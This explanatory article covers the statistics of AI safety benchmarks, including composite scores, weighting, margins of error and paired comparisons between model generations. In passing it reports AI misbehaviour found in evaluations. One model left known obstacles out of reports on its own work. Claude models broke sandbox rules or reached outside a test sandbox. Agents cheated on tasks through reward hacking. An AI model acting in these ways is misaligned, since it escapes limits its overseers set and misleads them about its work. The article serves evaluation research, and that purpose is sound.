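# Detecting real safety gains between AI model generations: benchmark noise, composite scores and margins of error

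## What it means for a newer model to score as safer

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts or scenarios for an AI model and a rule for deciding which responses count as safe. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run safety benchmarks before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testers run them too. Readers mostly use the published scores to compare model generations, meaning successive releases in one developer's product line. If the newer model scores higher, readers naturally take it to be safer.

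Developers can use "safer" in a narrower sense. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, write that by "safer than its predecessor" they mean that a model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". They define a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A better score does not by itself show that this propensity is lower, so that conclusion needs a separate argument.

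### From a prompt to a pass rate

The unit of a benchmark is the item: one test prompt or scenario, scored for one model. The tester sends the prompt to the model and hands the response to a judge, which may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) or another language model. The judge decides whether the response counts as safe. Write x = 1 for an item that the model passes and x = 0 for one that it fails. The pass rate over n items is then

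p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

the share of items on which the model gave the response that the benchmark counts as safe or correct.

Researchers make many choices in producing each x. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), developed at Stanford, combines five existing benchmarks into a standard suite. For the harmful prompts in the suite's current version, two language models grade each response on a five-point scale, and the item's score is the average of their grades. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the suite and counted an item as a pass only if both graders gave full marks. A more lenient cut-off would have raised pass rates without any change in the models being tested.

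Benchmarks also differ in what they test. Some consist of plainly harmful requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud, and the model passes by refusing or offering a safe alternative. A model that refuses everything would do well on such a test, so testers also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as how to "kill" a frozen program. Bias benchmarks test for stereotypes. The one in HELM Safety has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, most of them variations on templates. Truthfulness benchmarks measure how often a model states falsehoods, including the invented facts that developers call hallucinations.

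Other tests measure how well a model resists deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document or web page that the model will read. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to elicit a harmful response that succeed, so a lower rate is safer. The newest tests cover agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and mental health, and on whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users.

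Many separate scores are hard to take in, so testers often publish a composite score, a single number computed from several benchmark scores. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, combines five evaluations to balance refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer replaces a model called Old with one called New and tests both on five benchmarks. The models and numbers are fictitious, but the kinds of test resemble those in HELM Safety. In red-team dialogues, someone tries to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Scores are pass rates, so higher is better in every row, including over-refusal, where the model passes by answering a harmless request.

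| Benchmark | Items | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| Basic safety | 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Red-team dialogues | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| Over-refusal | 450 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Bias questions | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Equal-weight composite | | 0.932 | 0.944 | +0.012 |

The composite is the plain average of the five pass rates. For Old it is (0.80 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95) / 5 = 0.932, and for New it is 0.944. New passes 16 more items on harmful requests, one more on basic prompts, ten more on red-team dialogues and ten more on bias questions. It also refuses four or five more of the 450 harmless requests.

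New scored higher than Old on four of five safety measures and on the composite. Real comparisons can look more mixed. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The card also reports that the newer model more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its own work, and that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had regressed.

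### Three claims that a higher score can support

People use a rising score to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that New scored higher than Old on the items in the test. A stronger claim is that New would also score higher on other harmful requests, dialogues and questions of the same kind. The strongest is that New does less harm than Old once people work with it.

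If the claim about the test covers only the responses on file, checking it is close to arithmetic, and the main risk is that the judge graded them wrongly. Usually, though, the speaker means that New would score as safer again if somebody reran the test. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, and a judge can change its verdict too. A difference in procedure can also undermine the claim, for instance if the tester allowed more attempts to attack Old than to attack New.

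*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, a judge that looks for refusal phrases may grade Old correctly but misgrade New if New tends to answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest.

For the claim about similar items, the 400 harmful requests matter only as a sample of all the requests the benchmark's makers might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider set of similar questions.

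Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify the step from a sample to that universe. They had tests of prediction in mind, but the conditions fit a pass rate equally well:

- The test data must be independent of the model. Contamination, the presence of test prompts in a model's training data, breaks this condition.
- The items must be independent draws from one population. A thousand bias questions written from twenty templates carry less information than a thousand separate ones.
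- There must be enough items.

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and a comparison between models can hold even when their absolute scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. When researchers rebuilt it with fresh images, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their order stayed the same. This gives some support for comparing Old with New. However, error rates on ImageNet had fallen from 28.2% to 3.57% in five years, so those models were much further apart than scores of 0.97 and 0.98.

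A single benchmark can also contain different kinds of harmful request. HarmBench, the benchmark of 400 harmful requests in HELM Safety, includes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 of its items. A statistical model with a separate trait for each of these groups predicted held-out results better than the best model with a single trait (a prediction error, measured as log-loss, of 0.258 against 0.322). A higher HarmBench score may therefore come mostly from firmer refusals of copyright requests, in which case it gives little reason to expect firmer refusals of requests about weapons.

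### Random error, systematic error and importance

If the makers of the invented benchmark had written a different set of 400 harmful requests, Old might have scored 0.78 or 0.82 instead of 0.80. Sampling error is the part of a score that depends on which items of the same kind were chosen. It is random, so it raises the score on some draws and lowers it on others. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, in the same units as the score. For an average over n independent items, it equals s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the item results, a measure of how widely they scatter. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times as many items.

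A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. That distance is the margin of error, which is about four percentage points for Old's score of 0.80. The 95% means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh items, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the score the model would get on an endless supply of such items.

This kind of interval suits the claim about similar items. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, it is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and their selection adds no randomness. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST found such pairs among the 22 language models it analysed. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16%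 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time, and adding more test items does not reduce it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of an AI judge that rates a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Such an error distorts a comparison only if it affects the two models differently. If the judge overrates both Old and New by 0.03, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Error from contamination is less likely to cancel, because New's training data are usually more recent and so more likely to contain a public benchmark. If only New was trained on the benchmark, only New's score is inflated.

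Statistical significance is separate from practical importance. A difference is statistically significant if random error alone would rarely produce one so large. With a million independent items per model, a rise from 0.950 to 0.951 would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would choose a model because of it. On the 100 basic prompts, a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 could easily be noise, but if real, it would mean twice as many failures on requests that every model should refuse.

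### From the test to safety in use

The claim about use is subject to all of these errors and depends on more inferences. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four things that people confuse: a model's responses on a benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work that remains after human review, and the consequences. A score covers only the benchmark responses, and good evidence about one of the four is not enough to establish the next. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A later study found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

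The conditions in which a model is used can change its safety score more than a new generation does. Anthropic's Siren test, covered in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), gives Claude models routine tasks inside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed computing environment) and leaves something useful just outside it. Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules 25.8% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so 12.7% of the time. Anthropic also reported that recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases, but in about 2% or fewer when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) described the sandbox and its rules. The benefit of the newer model therefore depends heavily on what operators write in the system prompt. *NIST benchmark reliability*, which responds to a NIST draft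 and draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, cites field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark performance and their results in deployment more generally, though its own findings are preliminary.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure was the share of responses on one side of a two-way split, such as safe or unsafe. This measure ignores severity, so a rude joke and a working recipe for a poison each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, although a model may refuse a request at first and give way after a few follow-up questions. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask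 readers to take the counts as indicative, but even if these percentages were off by a few points, most benchmarks would still rely on a two-way measure and most would still test single exchanges.

A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests for sexual content (82.6%) and those concerning violence or extremism (84.7%). In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%. The formula multiplies each category's failure rate by its share of queries, which gives about 10 failures on sexual content and about 1.2 on violence or extremism per 1,000 queries. WildChat is not a representative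 sample, as the reviewers concede, and the formula does not account for severity. Within a single category, it also cannot change which of two models scores as safer, since it multiplies both failure rates by the same number.

In the worked example, Old fails 80 of the 400 harmful requests and New fails 64, but the table does not record which ones. Old's failures might be mostly crude insults while New's include usable instructions for a weapon, or the reverse, and each model's pass rate would be the same either way. Even if every figure in the table were free of error, the table would not show whether New is safer in use.

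## How benchmark results are combined into one safety score

In the worked example, New's composite of 0.944 depends on which five benchmarks the developer chose and on its weighting them equally. Anyone who builds a real composite has to choose benchmarks and weights too, and must also decide how to score the responses, which system to test and how to put different kinds of scores on one scale.

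### Which benchmarks go in

To build HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues listed risks from developers' acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. They then searched surveys of existing benchmarks for a good test of each risk. Version 1.0 covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and the team ran it on 24 models.

| Benchmark | Prompts at launch | Reason for including it | What the score records |
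|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social discrimination | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, plus a separate bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Requests that nearly anyone would call harmful | Harmfulness, as language models grade it |
| HarmBench | 321 | Resistance to jailbreaks | Harmfulness, as language models grade it |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | Attempts by people and models to draw out harmful behaviour | Harmfulness, as language models grade it |
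| XSTest | 450 | Borderline cases and needless refusals | Helpfulness or harmfulness, as language models grade it |

A composite can change how it runs a benchmark while keeping the benchmark's name. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which documents the data from version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, HELM Safety now has 400 HarmBench items and gives each request to the model directly. The original HarmBench evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. This part of the composite therefore now measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without an added attack, which is close to what SimpleSafetyTests already measures.

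The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a narrower definition of harm. Launched on 1 December 2026, it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add these areas later.

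The list of harms comes from a taxonomy that Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA developed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the taxonomy is part of a larger set of NVIDIA tools for finding and reducing risks in models. Both companies also develop models, so they helped define the harms on which their own and their competitors' models may be judged. This is less worrying than it would be for, say, political bias, because the index covers only harms that hardly anyone defends.

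The Safety Index combines five evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four come from public evaluations. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. None of the five tests bias, so a new model generation that improved only on bias questions would score higher on HELM Safety but not on the Safety Index.

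### How testers score the responses, and what they connect to

FORTRESS, after which FORTRESS-AA is named, uses several steps to produce a single score. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes over 1,010 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, 500 of them public. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for the crime's history. For every adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives a wrongdoer usable information. Three language models answer the questions, and the response's risk score is the percentage of questions to which a majority of them answer "yes". If the majority answers "yes" to two of five questions, the response scores 40, whereas a simpler judge would have to label it safe or unsafe. A fourth model checks whether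 the tested model refused the harmless prompt.

HELM Safety judges responses more simply, by averaging two language models' grades. For XSTest, this also differs from the original procedure. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the original study used a four-level scale, two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge. XSTest also mixes harmless prompts with unsafe ones that resemble them. A new model generation that answers more prompts of both kinds could gain on the harmless ones, lose on the unsafe ones and end with the same score.

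Testers also have to choose how to access each model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own endpoints, the services paying customers use. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. The research paper *FORTRESS* (2025) explains that developers often add filters that screen the user's input and the model's output. A proprietary model's score may therefore reflect its filters as well as the model itself, unlike an open-weight model's score.

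Artificial Analysis defends the arrangement as simulating how a motivated actor could use each model. That is reasonable, since a person who has downloaded a model can leave the filters off. But it complicates comparisons between generations. A proprietary model's score can rise because its developer installed a better filter in front of an unchanged model. And if a developer releases one generation with open weights and sells the next only through its own service, the two scores measure different kinds of system.

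### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores can be averaged only if they run in the same direction, with higher meaning safer, and have comparable ranges. An attack success rate of 0.12, where lower is safer, becomes a resistance rate of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. HELM Safety normalises its scores before taking their mean. BBQ accuracy already runs from 0 to 1, and a grade g on a scale from 1 to 5 can be converted to (g − 1) / 4, so a grade of 4 becomes 0.75.

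This conversion is a case of min-max scaling, which moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

With a grading scale the two ends are fixed in advance. Many composites instead take them from the models under test. Suppose the worst model in a group passes 0.60 of the harmful requests in the worked example and the best passes 0.90:

Old: (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.67
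New: (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.80

New's lead over Old is 0.04 before scaling and 0.13 after it, and it would change again if a weaker model joined the group.

A z-score expresses a result as a distance from the group's average, counted in standard deviations:

z = (x − m) / s,

where m is the group's mean and s its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

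Old: (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.10 = 0.5
New: (0.84 − 0.75) / 0.10 = 0.9

Z-scores depend less on the two most extreme models than min-max scaling does. But they have no fixed top or bottom, and a buyer would struggle to interpret a safety score of 0.9 standard deviations.

### Averages and weights

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, the sum of k scores divided by k:

A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k.

The research group EuroSafeAI uses it to grade models from 0 to 100. In EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, GPT-5.5 has scores of 59, 100 and 68:

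(59 + 100 + 68) / 3 = 75.7, rounded to 76.

The full marks on one dimension make up for the 59 on another. Any arithmetic mean allows such compensation.

HELM Safety's composite is also a plain mean of its benchmark scores. Three of its five benchmarks consist of attempts to get harmful responses, so they carry 60% of the weight. The harmless prompts that test for over-refusal are all in XSTest, which carries 20% and also includes unsafe prompts. Because every benchmark has the same weight regardless of its size, an item in a small benchmark affects the composite more than an item in a large one. In the worked example, one extra pass among the 100 basic prompts raises the composite as much as ten extra passes among the 1,000 red-team dialogues.

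A weighted mean makes the weights explicit:

W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

Take only harmful requests and over-refusal from the worked example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

Old: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.840
New: 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.868

A composite score can assign a weight to each category and divide that weight among the category's evaluations. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, lists the weights for another Artificial Analysis composite, the Intelligence Index v5.0, which measures capability. Its four categories count for 25% each. Within the knowledge work category, one evaluation counts for 15% of the total score and two others count for 5% each. Artificial Analysis also publishes a table of weights for its Decision Index, which tests models on tasks such as judging documents. With the weights and component scores, anyone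 can recompute a total or try other weights.

The Safety Index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones using what Artificial Analysis calls a refusal-weighted mean. Refusals count for more because the harms are so serious. Compliance is included to discourage blanket refusal, but how strongly it does so depends on the type of mean. In an arithmetic mean with the illustrative weights above, a model that refuses every request scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. A model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones scores slightly lower, at 0.74.

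A geometric mean closes this gap, because it multiplies the scores and takes the k-th root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ)^(1/k).

If any score is zero, so is the result. One low score also costs more than it would in an arithmetic mean:

Scores of 0.9 and 0.4, arithmetic mean: (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65
The same scores, geometric mean: √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60

When all the scores are high, the geometric and arithmetic means are nearly equal. Across the five benchmarks in the worked example, the geometric mean is 0.929 for Old and 0.942 for New, while the arithmetic mean is 0.932 for Old and 0.944 for New.

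### A composite taken apart

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, uses a geometric mean together with min-max scaling, and gives enough figures to redo the sum. Pal put 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The composite has four parts, all of them better when lower:

- the attack success rate with jailbreaks
- the share of replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
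- the rise in attack success that the jailbreaks cause, in percentage points
- the gap between attack success on cybercrime and on chemical, biological and similar weapons.

Because lower is better, the scaling runs from the top: (max − x) / (max − min). For DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, this gives:

Attack success: (70.8 − 12.0) / (70.8 − 9.4) = 0.958
Unclear replies: (31.1 − 0.8) / (31.1 − 0.6) = 0.993
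Rise under jailbreaks: (59.0 − 10.2) / (59.0 − 7.6) = 0.949
Gap between topics: (33.9 − 8.5) / (33.9 − 1.1) = 0.774
Composite: (0.958 × 0.993 × 0.949 × 0.774)^(1/4) = 0.91

Pal reports about 91 out of 100. Gemini-2.5-Pro gets 100 because it was the best of the twelve models on every part, although 9.4% of the jailbreaks still worked on it. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, resisted nearly 30% of the jailbreaks but gets 0, which means only that it came last in this group on at least one part.

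Two of the four parts measure almost the same thing. The rise under jailbreaks and the attack success rate have a correlation of 0.996 across the twelve models, so, as Pal points out, the composite counts attack success twice. The gap between topics is flawed because it rewards a model for failing at similar rates across topics. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, complied with 30.4% of the cybercrime requests and 27.3% of those about weapons. DeepSeek-V3 complied with only 14.8% and 6.3%, yet it scores 0.77 on this part, while Phi-3.5-mini scores 0.94.

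The gap is also the noisiest part of the composite. Each of the two rates used to calculate it comes from about 80 prompts, so DeepSeek-V3's gap of 8.5 points has a margin of error of roughly nine points. Pal gives 95% intervals for the attack success rates but not for the composite, which he labels "descriptive only" and says is not a calibrated metric. A reader who saw the score of 91 in a ranking, without the appendix, would have no reason to treat it so cautiously.

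### Letting the worst score decide

All the averages so far let a good score offset a bad one to some degree. Worst-component scoring rules this out:

M = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ).

In the worked example both models do worst on harmful requests:

Old: min(0.80, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95) = 0.80
New: min(0.84, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.96) = 0.84

The rule suits harms that good scores elsewhere can't offset, but its result depends only on the lowest score. If New's score on bias questions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.85, its lowest score would still be 0.84. The lowest score also often comes from the hardest benchmark, which may not be the one that measures the most serious harm.

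The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework that rates jailbreaks rather than models but faces the same problem of combining scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, raters grade four components from zero to three, and one of them, the capability that a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A safety composite could similarly cap the total score of any model that does badly on weapons requests. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft for now.

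### Seventeen separate scores

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that runs public competitions in attacking models, does not combine its benchmark results into one score. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports across nine risk areas. The company writes the benchmarks, tests newly released models on them and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

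The tracker's measures would be hard to average. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that a jailbreak gets through the model's safeguards in one attempt. For reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cites rates of compromise within 15 attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). An average that combined single-attempt and 15-attempt rates would therefore depend heavily on how many attempts each test allowed.

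Coverage is also uneven. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and nine for GPT-6.2 Sol, both from OpenAI, and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical misuse and 20 on reward hacking. Averaging each model's available results would compare Astra's performance on 16 tests with Neon's on eight.

The tracker's front page has no overall score, but Gray Swan still averages some results. Its reward-hacking rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheats constantly in a few of them can get the same rate as one that cheats occasionally in all of them. The front page also lists rates without margins of error, such as 1.4% for Astra and 2.3% for Sol on chemical misuse. Scale AI includes margins on its FORTRESS leaderboard, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 ± 2.34. HELM Safety's item-level results are public, so outsiders can calculate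 margins from the 32,400 responses for HarmBench and 36,450 for XSTest.

### The case for one number and the case for a profile

Kaiyom and colleagues built a standard suite because developers were reporting results on a narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks. Of the 24 models in their study, 13 had no public results on the five benchmarks they chose, and none had up-to-date results on all five. When developers decide which results to publish, a buyer cannot tell a safe model from one whose bad results are unpublished. If an outside group computes a composite score from a fixed list of tests, developers no longer make that decision.

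When safety scores are reported separately, different developers can each accurately advertise a first place. On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, at 2.3%. A buyer without safety staff would also struggle to weigh 17 rates against each other. Artificial Analysis aims its index at such users and decision-makers. NVIDIA, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, presents the index as a way to check that stronger safeguards "preserve useful model behavior".

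A fixed composite still leaves room for selection. Whoever builds it chooses the tests and weights instead of the developer, and as more composites appear, developers can choose which to quote. The advantage is that the builder sets the tests and weights once, in public, before the next model comes out.

The argument for reporting a profile of separate scores is that safety may not be one quantity. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) concludes from tests of text and image models that safety is "inherently multidimensional" and varies with the language, the medium and the way of testing. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) averages each model's scores over ten domains, and the means range from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores differed significantly between domains, so the means depend partly on which domains were chosen.

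*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analyses the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates an underlying trait using each item's difficulty and how well the item separates models with more of the trait from those with less. The analysis found three interpretable factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness. A composite that adds these two together can rise when a new generation refuses more but is no more truthful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also write that benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. Eight separate scores therefore hold much less than eight scores' worth of information, which is a reason to avoid reporting very long profiles of scores.

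Different buyers also need different parts of the profile. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says in the iAfrica article that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". A company that buys access through a developer's endpoint can rely on the developer's filters and may care more about over-refusal. On FORTRESS, the order of two models depends on how these measures are combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower risk score than OpenAI's o3, 12.96 against 16.01, but it refuses 21.07% of harmless prompts against o3's 7.42%. Scale AI ranks models by risk alone, which puts Claude ahead. If both measures are subtracted from 100 so that higher is better, and risk is weighted 0.75 and over-refusal 0.25, o3 leads by 86.1 to 85.0.

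A tester can report both a composite score and its components. EuroSafeAI prints the component scores beside the total, and Raschka keeps both for the Intelligence Index. The components are more useful for comparing generations. New's composite shows only that the overall score rose by 0.012. The five pass rates also show that harmful requests account for 0.008 of that rise, or two thirds, and that over-refusal got slightly worse.

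## Error from the limited number of test items

New's composite score is 0.012 higher than Old's on a test of 2,950 items. To judge whether sampling error alone could have produced that gap, readers can estimate its standard error from the pass rates and item counts.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen population of similar questions. If a model would pass a share p of that population, a randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of the item's score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

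p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

For n independent items the variances add up to np(1 − p). The pass rate is the sum of the item scores divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves a variance of p(1 − p) / n, and the standard error is its square root:

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Nobody knows the true p, so testers put in the observed rate. For Old on harmful requests, √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.020.

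The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards either end, so a pass rate of 0.97 has a smaller standard error than one of 0.80 from the same number of items. The pass-fail formula holds only for items scored 0 or 1. Averaged judges' grades, such as those in HELM Safety, need the general formula s / √n. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the pass-fail formula for fractional scores as well, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

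### The difference between two models, and the composite

If a tester gives Old and New separate sets of items, the two errors are independent and their variances add, even though one score is subtracted from the other:

SE(New − Old) = √(SE(New)² + SE(Old)²).

On harmful requests, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0183² + 0.0200²) = 0.027. The margin of error is therefore 0.053, which is larger than the gain of 0.04.

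A composite adds weights. Multiplying a score by w multiplies its variance by w², so the standard error of a weighted composite is the square root of the sum of squared weights times variances:

SE(W) = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₖ²SEₖ²).

| Benchmark | Items | SE, Old | SE, New | SE of the change, separate items | SE of the change, same items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 | 0.0200 | 0.0183 | 0.0271 | 0.0192 |
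| Basic safety | 100 | 0.0140 | 0.0099 | 0.0172 | 0.0125 |
| Red-team dialogues | 1,000 | 0.0054 | 0.0044 | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |
| Over-refusal | 450 | 0.0092 | 0.0103 | 0.0138 | 0.0098 |
| Bias questions | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0062 | 0.0093 | 0.0066 |

With five equal weights of 0.2:

Old: 0.2 × √(0.0200² + 0.0140² + 0.0054² + 0.0092² + 0.0069²) = 0.0055
New: 0.2 × √(0.0183² + 0.0099² + 0.0044² + 0.0103² + 0.0062²) = 0.0049
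Change: √(0.0055² + 0.0049²) = 0.0074

The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0074 = 0.014, so the 95% interval for the gain of 0.012 runs from −0.002 to 0.026. The interval includes zero, so the developer has not established that New would outscore Old on other items of the same kinds.

Most of this uncertainty comes from two benchmarks. Harmful requests account for 54% of the variance of the change, and the basic prompts account for 22% despite being only 100 of the 2,950 items. Adding 400 harmful requests would cut the composite's margin of error from 0.0144 to 0.0123, while adding 2,000 items split between red-team dialogues and bias questions would cut it only to 0.0141.

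The composite formula is valid only when each component has its own items. It would not work for Pal's jailbreak score, because all four parts come from the same prompts and their errors are therefore correlated. It also does not apply directly to a geometric mean or a worst-component score, because neither is a weighted sum.

### Comparing the models item by item

Developers usually run both generations on the same items. Nearly every model refuses harmful requests that are easy to recognise, but most models fail to refuse well-disguised ones. A sample with many disguised requests therefore lowers both scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared error, which a paired comparison takes into account.

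For pass-fail items the calculation needs only two counts. Let b be the number of items that New passes and Old fails, and c the number that Old passes and New fails. The items on which the models agree cancel. The gain is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Old fails on 80 harmful requests and New on 64, so their pass rates are 0.80 and 0.84 and b − c is 16, however many failures they share. The standard error falls as the overlap grows. If the failures overlapped only by chance, both models would fail on about 13 requests, b would be 67 and c would be 51. The standard error would then be 0.027, the same as for separate items. If both failed on 42 requests, b would be 38, c would be 22, and the standard error would be 0.019. If New failed only on requests that Old also failed, b would be 16, c would be 0, and the standard error would be 0.010.

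Miller gives an equivalent formula in terms of r, the correlation between the two models' item scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE(New)² + SE(Old)² − 2 × r × SE(New) × SE(Old)).

The case with 42 shared failures corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5 on all five benchmarks, the standard error of the change in the composite drops from 0.0074 to just over 0.0052, and the margin of error drops from 0.014 to 0.010. The gain of 0.012 then exceeds its margin, as it would with any common correlation above about 0.31.

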